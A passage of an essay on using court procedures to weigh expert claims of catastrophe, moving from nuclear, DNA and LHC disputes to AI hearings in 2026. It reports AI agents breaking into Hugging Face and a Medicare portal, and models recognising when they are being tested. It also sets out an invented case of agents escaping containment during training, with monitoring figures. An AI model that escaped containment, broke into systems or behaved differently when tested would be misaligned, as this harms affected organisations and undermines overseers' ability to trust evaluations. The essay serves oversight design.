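His legal route has also narrowed. In *Harris Stanley Coal*, the trial judge had found that the ground would possibly, even probably, slip, a finding nobody could make about the Earth falling into a black hole. In November 2008, the Supreme Court held in *Winter v. NRDC* that a plaintiff who wants to stop an activity before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

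The LHC has since run at nearly its full design energy, and physicists have found the Higgs boson but no black holes. This is some evidence that they were right about its safety, though nobody would have survived to observe the alternative. Johnson himself thought disaster was very unlikely, but he objected that nobody independent of CERN had been able to question the people who said so.

### Citizens question the Atomic Energy Commission

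Critics of American nuclear power did get that chance in 1972. A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, so if a pipe bursts and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must flood the core before the fuel melts. Small-scale tests in Idaho had raised doubts about whether enough water would reach the core. In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, adopted interim safety criteria that took effect at once (court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). It then held a public hearing on whether to keep them.

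Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen electricity companies and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. The three board members who heard the evidence were AEC employees. The manufacturers and electricity companies had billions of dollars at stake, and the AEC's staff were defending criteria their own agency had already approved.

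The citizens' groups got technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had grown out of protests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over the military uses of science. Daniel Ford, who had studied economics, and Henry Kendall, a physicist, did much of the work. Ford had learned enough about emergency cooling to question engineers. At a related hearing, the critics' lawyer asked permission for Ford to cross-examine, to avoid "whispering back and forth", according to a transcript published by the NRC, which succeeded the AEC as regulator.

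The questioning exposed a disagreement among specialists that the AEC had kept largely private. Two of its own, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in an internal memo that the computer calculations were not good enough to justify licensing reactors. Philip Rittenhouse, an engineer at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, named more than two dozen other experts who shared his reservations. Cross-examination worked well here because the critics only had to get the people who knew most about the cooling systems to admit under oath that they were unsure, rather than prove that the systems would fail.

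Some experts avoided such questions. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the AEC chairman that neither its members nor its staff should take part in person, because the committee gave the public only written consensus reports. In October 1972 it answered the citizens' groups' questions in a sworn written statement (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972). Written answers can be more careful than spoken ones, but a committee that reports only its consensus can hide the kind of doubt that Rittenhouse revealed.

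The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973, with about 125 days of sessions and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC announced its decision that December, nearly two years after the hearing began. It lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) and tightened the rules for the calculations.

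The interim criteria remained in force during the delay and the AEC could keep issuing licences under them, so the delay did not protect the public. In a lawsuit described in the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), plaintiffs asked a court to stop reactors licensed under those criteria from operating. They alleged that the AEC had ignored both its advisory committee and the heads of its own cooling research, but the suit failed.

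Later evidence supported the engineers more than their critics, at least on the narrow question of whether the emergency cooling would work. In tests that began in 1978, researchers in Idaho drained the coolant from a small working reactor, and the emergency systems generally kept the fuel cooler than the official calculations had predicted. In 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations. But in 1979 part of a reactor core had melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water. The experts had argued for 125 days, mostly about whether the water would reach the core and much less about whether someone might reduce the flow.

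### Vermont Yankee

The AEC chose to allow cross-examination in 1972. Some judges wanted to require agencies to allow it whenever they wrote rules on difficult scientific questions. A case about the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant involved an AEC rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste. At the hearing on the rule, an AEC official gave assurances that the waste could be stored safely, but environmental groups could not cross-examine him. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit set aside part of the rule, partly because the AEC had not tested his assurances properly.

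The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). When an agency makes general rules, the law usually requires it to publish a proposal, accept comments and explain its decision. The Court held that judges may not normally require more procedures than the statutes do. If they could, agencies would never know in advance which procedures would satisfy a court, so they would hold something like a full trial every time to be safe.

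Under the ruling, judges can still strike down a rule that the evidence does not support, and agencies can still choose to allow cross-examination. Congress can also require cross-examination, as it had done in the 1970s for some rules on trade practices and toxic chemicals. But people who think an agency's experts are wrong cannot expect a court to give them the chance to cross-examine that Ford had. They have to persuade the agency or Congress, and an agency that is confident of its experts has little reason to agree.

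### Unequal sides at Sizewell

Britain held a still longer hearing over Sizewell B, a reactor that the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. Objectors feared a serious release of radiation and doubted that the country needed the plant. In a British public inquiry, an inspector hears the parties and advises a minister, who makes the decision. The inspector for Sizewell B was Sir Frank Layfield, an experienced planning barrister. His inquiry sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament.

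The CEGB could draw on its own engineers, economists and barristers, and its customers ultimately paid for them. Many of the objectors depended on donations and volunteers. They asked for public money before the inquiry opened. Suffolk county council's policy committee supported the request, but the electricity workers' unions, whose members might benefit from the new plant, opposed it. Hansard (1982) records that Layfield passed the objectors' arguments to the energy secretary, Nigel Lawson, who refused the request.

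Running the inquiry had cost the government and the CEGB about £3.2 million by March 1986, not counting what the parties spent on their own cases. In 2002 a minister told Parliament that the official figure was £2.5 million and that the full cost was several times higher (Hansard (2002)). Paying a few independent engineers and economists to help the objectors would have added little to the total.

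Layfield recommended approval in a report published in January 1987, and the government gave its consent two months later. By then the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine had exploded, but its design was very different. Layfield also urged the government to say how much nuclear risk people should have to tolerate. The safety regulator responded in 1988, proposing that a new nuclear station should expose no member of the public to more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year.

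Sizewell B began producing electricity in 1995 and has not had a major accident. This record is consistent with Layfield's finding that the plant would be safe enough, but cannot confirm it, because a reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year would probably also run for thirty years without one.

The economic case fared worse. In *Meeting of closed minds*, the economist John Kay argues that the station made no financial sense and that the inquiry should have seen this. The CEGB presented a detailed computer model of the whole electricity system, but its assumptions about fuel prices and building costs were unrealistic. A CEGB witness spoke of "closed expertise", meaning subjects on which only the CEGB was competent to give an opinion. Kay also blames the objectors, who he says had nothing useful to offer on costs and preferred general complaints about the modern world.

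He does not consider whether public money might have changed that. An objector with no economist can hardly find the weak assumption in an economist's model. Layfield tried to make up for this by hiring consultants, but by Kay's account the objectors found them more threatening than helpful. Kay would have given the inspector the power and resources to investigate for himself, instead of leaving him to choose between the parties' cases.

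Kay thinks the truth about nuclear costs came out about three years later, when the government prepared to sell the electricity industry. Ministers, advisers and company directors learned that they would be personally liable for what they told investors, and the government withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale. If he is right, the threat of liability brought out the truth after 340 days of hearings had failed to. Kay concedes that his verdict on Sizewell relies partly on hindsight, and he wrote it in 2001, before worries about carbon emissions and expensive gas made nuclear power more attractive.

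### The Cambridge residents

The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked faster and with much less money. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which transfers genes from one organism into another, often a gut bacterium. Critics warned that an altered bacterium might escape and start an epidemic. The scientists who wanted the laboratory needed it for their research. Their opponents had less to gain professionally, but some belonged to political groups that had long criticised how scientists used their power.

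The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just issued guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of containment, from P1 for the safest to P4 for the most dangerous. The city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a nine-person Experimentation Review Board. None of the members did scientific research, though several worked in public health. A heating-oil dealer chaired the board, and its members included a structural engineer and a nun who worked at a local hospital.

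The board met through the autumn, usually twice a week. Its members spent the early sessions learning the biology, then questioned scientists from both sides and visited laboratories. They also staged a debate, listening like a jury as opposing scientists argued their cases and challenged each other. Unlike jurors, they could ask their own questions, call someone back and spend weeks on a point they had not understood.

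In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The city made these rules law the next month. According to the National Library of Medicine, the committees that supervised the research had to include representatives of laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and workers had to meet safety requirements. Technicians would probably be the first to catch anything that escaped, and they had less reason than the lead scientist to overlook a spill.

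The Harvard Crimson reported that scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said its members had educated themselves well and shown sober judgement. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. Wald's praise is better evidence than Meselson's that the process was fair, because Wald's side did not get its way, but it does not show that the board reached the right answer.

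Cambridge kept monitoring the research through a new Biohazards Committee, which three former board members advised to conduct a broad review (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). By then, many scientists who had raised the alarm thought they had exaggerated the danger. Experts on infectious disease had concluded that the weakened bacterium used in most experiments could not settle in a healthy human gut or become an epidemic germ just because it carried foreign DNA. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979, and the city became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

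The board's decision therefore looks sensible in hindsight, but it was easier than most. The board could allow the research, add inexpensive precautions and tighten or loosen them later, so it did not have to work out the probability of an epidemic. It could also build on detailed guidelines that specialists had already written. A board that had to choose between banning a technology and leaving it alone would have needed to know much more about the risk.

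### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a permanent institution for disputes like these. In 1976, a presidential task force that he chaired published a plan to test it. The press called the institution the science court, although it would have had no power to issue orders.

A government agency would first choose a policy question that depended on disputed science, such as whether to allow a food additive. Each side would appoint a case manager, who would list the factual statements that mattered most to its argument. Each statement had to be one that an experiment or observation could in principle settle, such as "the additive causes tumours in rats at this dose", which ruled out policy recommendations such as "the government should ban the additive".

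The other side would then accept or challenge each statement. A mediator would try to narrow the differences, and the case managers would argue the rest before a panel of judges, with cross-examination and a referee to keep order. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields whom both sides had accepted as unprejudiced. They would publish their findings on each disputed statement and say where knowledge was lacking, but make no policy recommendations.

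The design would have corrected several of the faults at Sizewell and in the LHC cases. Its judges could follow a technical argument, and their careers would not depend on the answer because they came from neighbouring fields. Unlike a court-appointed panel, they would leave partisans to find the weaknesses in each other's evidence. The list of accepted statements might have been useful even if the judges had never ruled, because opponents often do not know how much they agree on.

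The Department of Commerce helped hold a large meeting about the plan in September 1976, and the idea had prominent supporters. But President Ford lost the election that November, and the next administration did not carry out the experiment. The plan also gave the parties little reason to volunteer. A company that already had its permit could only lose by reopening the scientific questions, and campaigners who were winning public support did not want to limit themselves to scientific claims about rats.

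Minnesota came closest to trying a science court. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered one to farmers protesting against a high-voltage power line, which they feared would harm their health. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line and who should bear its burdens. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the electricity companies finished the line. Kantrowitz later organised smaller exercises on the same principles, but no government has adopted the full procedure.

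Critics such as the physicist Barry Casper and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin objected that facts and values are too entangled for any court to separate. The AEC faced this problem in 1972, when it had to consider whether emergency cooling works. The answer depends on how large a pipe break the engineers must assume, and whether they must also assume that a pump fails at the same time. Those assumptions reflect how much people are willing to spend on safety. Kantrowitz could reply that a case manager should write them into the statement, for example "if the largest pipe breaks and one pump fails, the fuel will stay below 2,200 degrees". Judges can assess that statement without deciding whether the reactor is safe enough. But somebody still has to choose which accidents to ask about, and a court that considered only burst pipes would have missed the operator errors that contributed to the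 accident at Three Mile Island.

Values also affect how much evidence the judges should require, just as they affect a court's standard of proof. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a similar value judgment about whether the evidence is sufficient whenever they accept a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is correct.

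The separation still has some value despite Rudner's point. When the four physicists called a limit of 1 in 5,000 comfortable, they combined a calculation that few outsiders could check and an opinion about acceptable risk, on which they had no special authority. A science court could have struck out "comfortable", made them defend the number against a well-prepared opponent, and left everyone else to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

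## Using court procedures to judge AI catastrophe claims

No government has set up anything like Kantrowitz's science court for AI. People who warn of a catastrophe, and companies that say they can prevent one, speak at hearings, send documents to regulators or debate in front of an audience. Each forum uses only some of a court's procedures.

| Forum | Oath | Compelled documents | Questions from an informed opponent | Written findings |
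|---|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional committee | Optional | Yes, by subpoena | Seldom | Optional |
| New York City Council, October 2026 | Yes | The Council has the power | No | Not required |
| Australian parliamentary committee, October 2026 | Optional and unusual | Yes, but hard to enforce abroad | No | Yes, a report to Parliament |
| European Commission | No, but it can fine companies for false information | Yes, and access to models | Partly, from its own experts | Yes, with reasons |
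| Public debate | No | No | Yes | No |

### The present forums

Deliberately misleading a congressional committee can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, and members usually question them in five-minute turns, so a three-minute answer uses up most of a member's turn.

Committees do better when they question witnesses separately. In December 2026, leaders of two House committees spent a day privately questioning Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about how its chips had reached China. They questioned the company's general counsel the next day, and lawmakers said he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). *Congress embraces oversight of Nvidia after years of deference to Trump* (2026) reports that Huang then testified for more than three hours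 as the only witness before the Senate Banking Committee. These sessions were about export controls, but the same method would work with two engineers who had seen the same failed safety test.

Senators also hear about AI risk in private. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders had arranged a briefing for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three take the danger seriously, so a senator who wanted to hear objections would have had to raise them.

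The New York City Council held its hearing on 5 October 2026, before all 51 members. The speaker, Julie Menin, was promoting a set of AI bills, including one that would require outside validation of AI systems before companies sell or deploy them in the city. Meta accepted her invitation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to testify under oath only after she authorised subpoenas (Stan, *'These firms owe it to the public'*, 2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear until 16 October, when it sent a government affairs director by video after the Council threatened to go to court (Swissinfo, *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*). The Council had rarely used its subpoena power. *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (City & State, 2026) reported in August that Menin had not issued one in her first eight months.

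According to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, 106 people spoke on 5 October in just over ten hours, taking 830 turns that averaged about 44 seconds. The committee's report is dated three days before the hearing, so it briefed members on the subject but could not take the witnesses' testimony into account. Legislators can also write an account afterwards, as Senator Gonzalez did, panel by panel, for a January hearing on AI risks (New York State Senate, 2026).

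On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney after one of the company's AI agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Sam Altman declined to appear. Australian committees can order people to attend and produce documents, but they can do little about an executive who stays in California. They seldom put witnesses under oath, though misleading a committee can be contempt of Parliament.

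The European Commission has the strongest powers over documents. The EU's AI Act lets it demand records from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and fine a company that supplies false or incomplete information. A scientific panel of experts advises the Commission and can formally alert it to a model that seems to pose a serious risk. The panel's members must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests. Most of this work happens on paper and in private, so outside critics cannot question the developer, and the public mainly sees the result.

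Public debates supply the informed opponent that the hearings lack. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. The sceptics won because the organisers judge the result by the change in votes. Neither pair could make the other produce documents, and the vote measured persuasion rather than accuracy.

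### Disclosing stakes and test results

A committee could easily require witnesses to list their pay and past cases, as court experts must. Witnesses in the House of Representatives already fill in a form about money from the American and foreign governments, but it doesn't cover shares in AI companies. A better form would cover shares, employers, funders and any job the witness expects to take. Former employees should fill it in too, since some still own shares in the company they criticise.

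Requiring experts to disclose their funding would probably help less than people hope. Both sides in the AI dispute have a stake in the outcome, and experiments on the hired-gun effect suggest that talk of money can make listeners distrust an expert without making them better judges of the evidence. Opponents could also abuse the requirement. For example, a company with a large legal department could take up most of a small research group's time with repeated demands for its donor list.

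Disclosure of test results is more useful, because outsiders can interpret a developer's silence only if they know which tests it has run. A law would have to require developers to list every dangerous-capability test they had run, including those whose details they may keep confidential, and to report incidents by a deadline. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of breaches. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report from December carried by WPXI, lists compulsory incident reporting among the leading proposals in Washington, though there was no clear consensus on what a final law should include.

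Developers could respond by testing less, since a test they never ran can't produce damaging results, so the law would need to require a minimum set of tests. They could also overwhelm a regulator with documents, as the parties nearly did to Pointer's panel, or claim that everything is a security secret. A regulator has some defence against this if its staff are cleared to read the secret material, but a city council has almost none.

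### Testing reliability without silencing witnesses

A legislature has no jury to protect, so it doesn't need a rule like Rule 702 to exclude witnesses. It could still ask that rule's questions about each important claim and publish the answers. Staff might sort claims into measurements others can repeat, incidents someone has investigated, causal arguments, and personal estimates.

The New York witnesses supplied most of these, as reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they followed their developers' intentions. OpenAI's records could confirm or refute that. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and people do not check it very carefully.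 Logs would show how long reviewers spend on that code. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", an estimate that belongs with those Russell could not explain at his deposition.

A committee has to sort reassurances the same way. Company representatives told the Council that they were intensely focused on safety. That statement offers no measurement, incident or argument, and a committee should give it less weight than Turner's guess, which at least named an outcome and a probability.

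Politicians are unlikely to do the sorting well, since even judges, who screen experts as part of their job, did badly in the experiments. Congress once had specialists for such work in its Office of Technology Assessment, whose governing board had equal numbers from both parties, but it closed the office in 1995 to save money. A neutral body can therefore lose its influence through budget cuts as well as through capture. An agency close to the industry could label every warning "speculative" until the accident happened, and a campaigner could get the best label by running a repeatable test in a scenario that would never occur.

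A committee that demands too much evidence can miss real dangers. If a committee had decided in the spring of 2026 to hear only about dangers that had already appeared outside a laboratory, it would have turned away a witness who warned that agents might secretly cooperate to break into another company. OpenAI's agents did so that July. But the attack does not show that the same witness's estimate of extinction risk is reliable, and a committee that believed every untested warning would have no way to choose between them.

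Under a fair rule, people could present a warning that nobody can test yet. The warning would be labelled as untested, and its proponents would be asked what they expect to see in the next year or two if they are right. Sceptics should answer the same question. An untested warning could then justify ordering a cheap test, but not a ban.

### Questioners who know the subject

The New York Council put witnesses under oath, but had little of the preparation, time and expertise that cross-examination needs. Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know the chance, and did not think it mattered whether it was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

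Dwyer's answer was better than that, because Menin had named no event or period, so any number would have been hard to interpret. If the harm is large enough, 1 per cent and 20 per cent would both justify acting, and the exact figure would not change the decision. Dwyer had also said, much more usefully, that companies should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. A prepared lawyer would have asked whether OpenAI had written such a case for the model it was training that week, and who had tried to refute it.

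The Australian committee had a similar opportunity. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for break-ins like OpenAI's and had found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A specialist would have asked what share of break-ins the search catches. Anthropic could hide 100 known break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it finds 60, the search would have a 40 per cent chance of missing a single real break-in.

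The witnesses were also not always the people who knew most. Dwyer works on policy, Kwon on strategy and SpaceXAI's witness on government affairs. American civil courts address this problem with Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The questioning side lists its topics in advance, and the company must prepare its witness to answer with all the information reasonably available to the company. An answer of "I don't know" then counts against the company. A committee could adopt this rule now, give one staff lawyer an hour with each witness, and let technical experts from both sides suggest questions.

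Cross-examination did little to help mock jurors spot subtle flaws, but at the 1972 reactor hearing it got insiders to admit their doubts. A committee should therefore use it mainly to find out what a developer's own staff knew, and expect it to help less in judging arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

Hostile questioning can also deter the insiders whose testimony it needs. A company's allies on a committee could spend the hour on a whistleblower's private life, and critics could treat an engineer's honest "I might be wrong" as a confession. The chair has to be willing to stop both. Some questions that sound sharp also reveal little. Asking a company which safeguard it would resist most is one example, because it may resist a rule that would work or one that would cost a great deal and achieve nothing. NYC Public Advocate (2026) records that Jumaane Williams, the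 city's elected watchdog, asked the companies this question, and treats the answer as a sign of what lawmakers should pursue.

Menin also demanded that the companies commit under oath to holding back models that fail safety evaluations, but an oath does not make a promise evidence. A company that makes such a promise sincerely and drops it a year later has not committed perjury, and only a law or a contract would bind it to the promise.

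### Neutral panels and the problem of equal time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the most ambitious neutral account of AI risks. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It covers the evidence without recommending policies, which is close to what Kantrowitz wanted from his judges. It found that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it, but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that experts disagree about how likely such an escape is, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good test results are less reassuring.

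The Hugging Face attack five months later is consistent with the first finding, because OpenAI regained control of its agents. But it shows how quickly an annual report can become outdated. The project has published shorter updates between editions, and a regulator relying on such a panel would need them after every serious incident.

Bengio, who chairs the report, has warned of extinction, so a sceptic can reasonably object to him as chair, just as Bengio's allies would object to LeCun. The large number of contributors and national advisers limits what any chair can do, but governments that want a particular answer can nominate people who will give it. Excluding everyone with a stake, as Pointer's selection panel did, would leave out most of the people who have trained a frontier model. It is probably better to keep those people as witnesses and fill the panel from related fields such as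 computer security, statistics and accident investigation.

A panel can also tell legislators how expert opinion is distributed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance.

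These answers do not show how large the risk is, and only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted replied, in 2023, before agents had attacked anyone. But the answers suggest that serious concern is not a fringe opinion in the field and that near-certainty of doom is not the usual one. A committee that hears one witness from each extreme should therefore add a third who describes the whole range of opinion, and give more time to whichever side has more evidence on the point under discussion.

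Both sides should still get equal time to answer accusations and correct misquotations, however few people support one of them. A small minority may have found a flaw that everyone else missed, so a panel should report the best-supported dissent and how many people hold it.

### What happened when forecasters wrote down their disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something like a court's joint statement for AI and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The two groups spent weeks reading each other's arguments, talking and looking for questions whose answers might change their minds.

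The worried group and the sceptics did not converge. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. The groups then looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would reduce the gap. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

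The two groups came closer to agreement when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes. The sceptics' median was then 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon a catastrophe might happen and how it might come about, which a legislator might never learn from hearing two opposing witnesses.

Forecasters' track records have not settled the matter. In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due from a larger forecasting tournament it ran in 2022. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the AI specialists had put it at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But the institute found no clear link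 between people's accuracy on near-term questions and how much existential risk they expected, so a legislator could not simply side with the more accurate forecasters.

A joint statement on AI risk would therefore help narrow disputes about facts, but it is unlikely to produce a shared probability of extinction. It needs experts who know the evidence well enough to concede a point, and a rule that keeps lawyers and press officers out. The side that benefits from confusion can refuse to agree to anything, but a regulator can discourage this by publishing each refused statement with the reason for the refusal.

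### Blinded reviewers and evaluators inside the company

Researchers who study AI behaviour spend much of their time reading transcripts and judging what a model was doing, such as whether it hid a file or just saved it in an odd place. Allegiance can influence these judgements, as it can the scoring of psychopathic traits. An intermediary could remove the developer's name from the transcripts, mix them with transcripts from other companies' models, and send them to two reviewers who do not know who is paying or which answer the client wants.

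Blinding reviewers should reduce allegiance and would cost little. But a reviewer may recognise a model from its style, and a developer that picks the transcripts can leave out the worst ones. The developer could also commission five reviews and publish only the most favourable, so each review should be publicly registered before it starts. Blinding can't help with a forecast like Turner's, because there is no anonymous file for a reviewer to score.

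In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged a nearly opposite arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators there can see failed tests, ask the engineers about them and learn of an incident the same day. By December, according to the Associated Press, bills that would require continuous independent evaluation were among the leading proposals in Congress, but for now the arrangement depends on the companies' consent.

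Access on that scale puts independence at risk. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers for a year may come to share their views and may hope to work for the company. The American nuclear regulator has faced this problem since it began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s, and it has generally moved them after no more than seven years. AI evaluators would need a similar limit, pay from a common fund instead of from the company they inspect, and the right to report a danger to the government without the company's permission. A second team could score a blinded sample of the same transcripts to check for drift in the first team's scoring.

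### An invented case: may the developer resume training?

The following case and its figures are imaginary. During a training run, a developer's AI agents escape their isolated test environment and break into a hospital group's computers. The developer stops the run, and two months later it wants to resume. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reports that OpenAI told the Council in a letter that strengthening safeguards "can mean pausing training". American developers ordinarily decide when to resume, but in this imaginary case a law gives that decision to a regulator.

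She begins by replacing "Is this model safe?" with questions that evidence can answer:

- How did the agents get out, and have the developer's engineers closed that route?
- How often do agents escape from the repaired environment when testers encourage them to try?
- How quickly do the monitors notice an escape, and can staff then stop it?
- What is the chance that, if training resumes, another escape will cause serious damage within six months?

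The developer hands over its logs, every containment test it has run and any internal messages in which staff objected to restarting. Regulator staff with security clearance read the parts that would help an attacker. A public fund pays an independent specialist, the challenger, to examine the material and argue against restarting. Competitors may not contribute to the fund for this case, because they would gain from a longer pause. Both sides' experts declare their shareholdings and funders, and each side says how many experts it consulted.

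The developer's expert and the challenger then meet without lawyers and write a joint statement. They agree that a misconfigured server let the agents out and that engineers have fixed it. They also agree that no agent has escaped in 300 attempts since then, and that the monitors raised an alarm within ten minutes in 190 of 200 staged escapes. They disagree about how much this proves. No escapes in 300 attempts is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about 1 per cent per attempt, and six months of training would give the agents many thousands of chances.

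At the hearing, the challenger asks the developer's head of security which version of the model was used in the 300 attempts. It was the version from before the pause, and further training will make the model more capable. Blinded reviewers have also found that in a fifth of the transcripts the agent remarked that it was probably being tested. The developer's expert then questions the challenger, who concedes that he can't estimate the probability of extinction and that the monitors would probably catch most escapes. Asked what would change his mind, he says he would accept a restart if each new version passed the containment tests before training continued.

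A panel of three, drawn from computer security, accident investigation and statistics, answers each question in writing. It estimates a 2 per cent chance of a damaging escape within six months if training resumes without new conditions. Its members' individual estimates range from 1 to 5 per cent. The panel's estimate is still a judgement, but it concerns a defined event before a fixed date, so the regulator can track how well her panels forecast.

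The regulator estimates that such an escape would cause $20 billion in damage. Refusing permission for six months would cost the developer and its customers $600 million and prevent all of the damage. She could also allow training with conditions: no internet connection, a containment test for each new version, and an outside evaluator with the power to stop the run. These conditions would cost $100 million and prevent four-fifths of the damage.

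| Decision | Cost of the measure | Damage if an escape would otherwise happen | Expected total at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume freely | $0 | $20 billion | $400 million |
| Resume with conditions | $100 million | $4 billion | $180 million |
| Refuse for six months | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |

The conditions cost $100 million and would prevent $16 billion of the damage from an escape, so they are worth imposing if the chance of an escape is above about 0.6 per cent. Refusal costs another $500 million and would prevent the remaining $4 billion, so it is the better choice only if the chance is above 12.5 per cent. Every panel member's estimate is between these thresholds. The regulator can therefore publish her decision to allow training with conditions without settling which member is right.

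Her figure of $20 billion for the average damage matters more than the panel's disagreement. Someone who thinks an escape could start something far worse might put the figure at $200 billion. The threshold for refusing would then fall to 1.25 per cent, and she should refuse because the panel's estimate is 2 per cent. Cross-examining the security staff would not produce the damage figure, because it depends on a chain of events nobody has observed and on how much weight to give future generations. The law should specify who chooses the figure, and she should publish it with her reasons so that the legislature can overrule her.

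She grants permission on 1 June and sets a review for 1 September. The evaluator must stop the run early if any agent makes an unauthorised connection or a new version fails its containment test. At the September review, the challenger can bring new evidence, and the developer can ask her to drop any condition that has proved useless. Permission expires on 1 December unless the developer applies again with new evidence. She refuses the new application if the panel cannot make an estimate because the developer has withheld logs.
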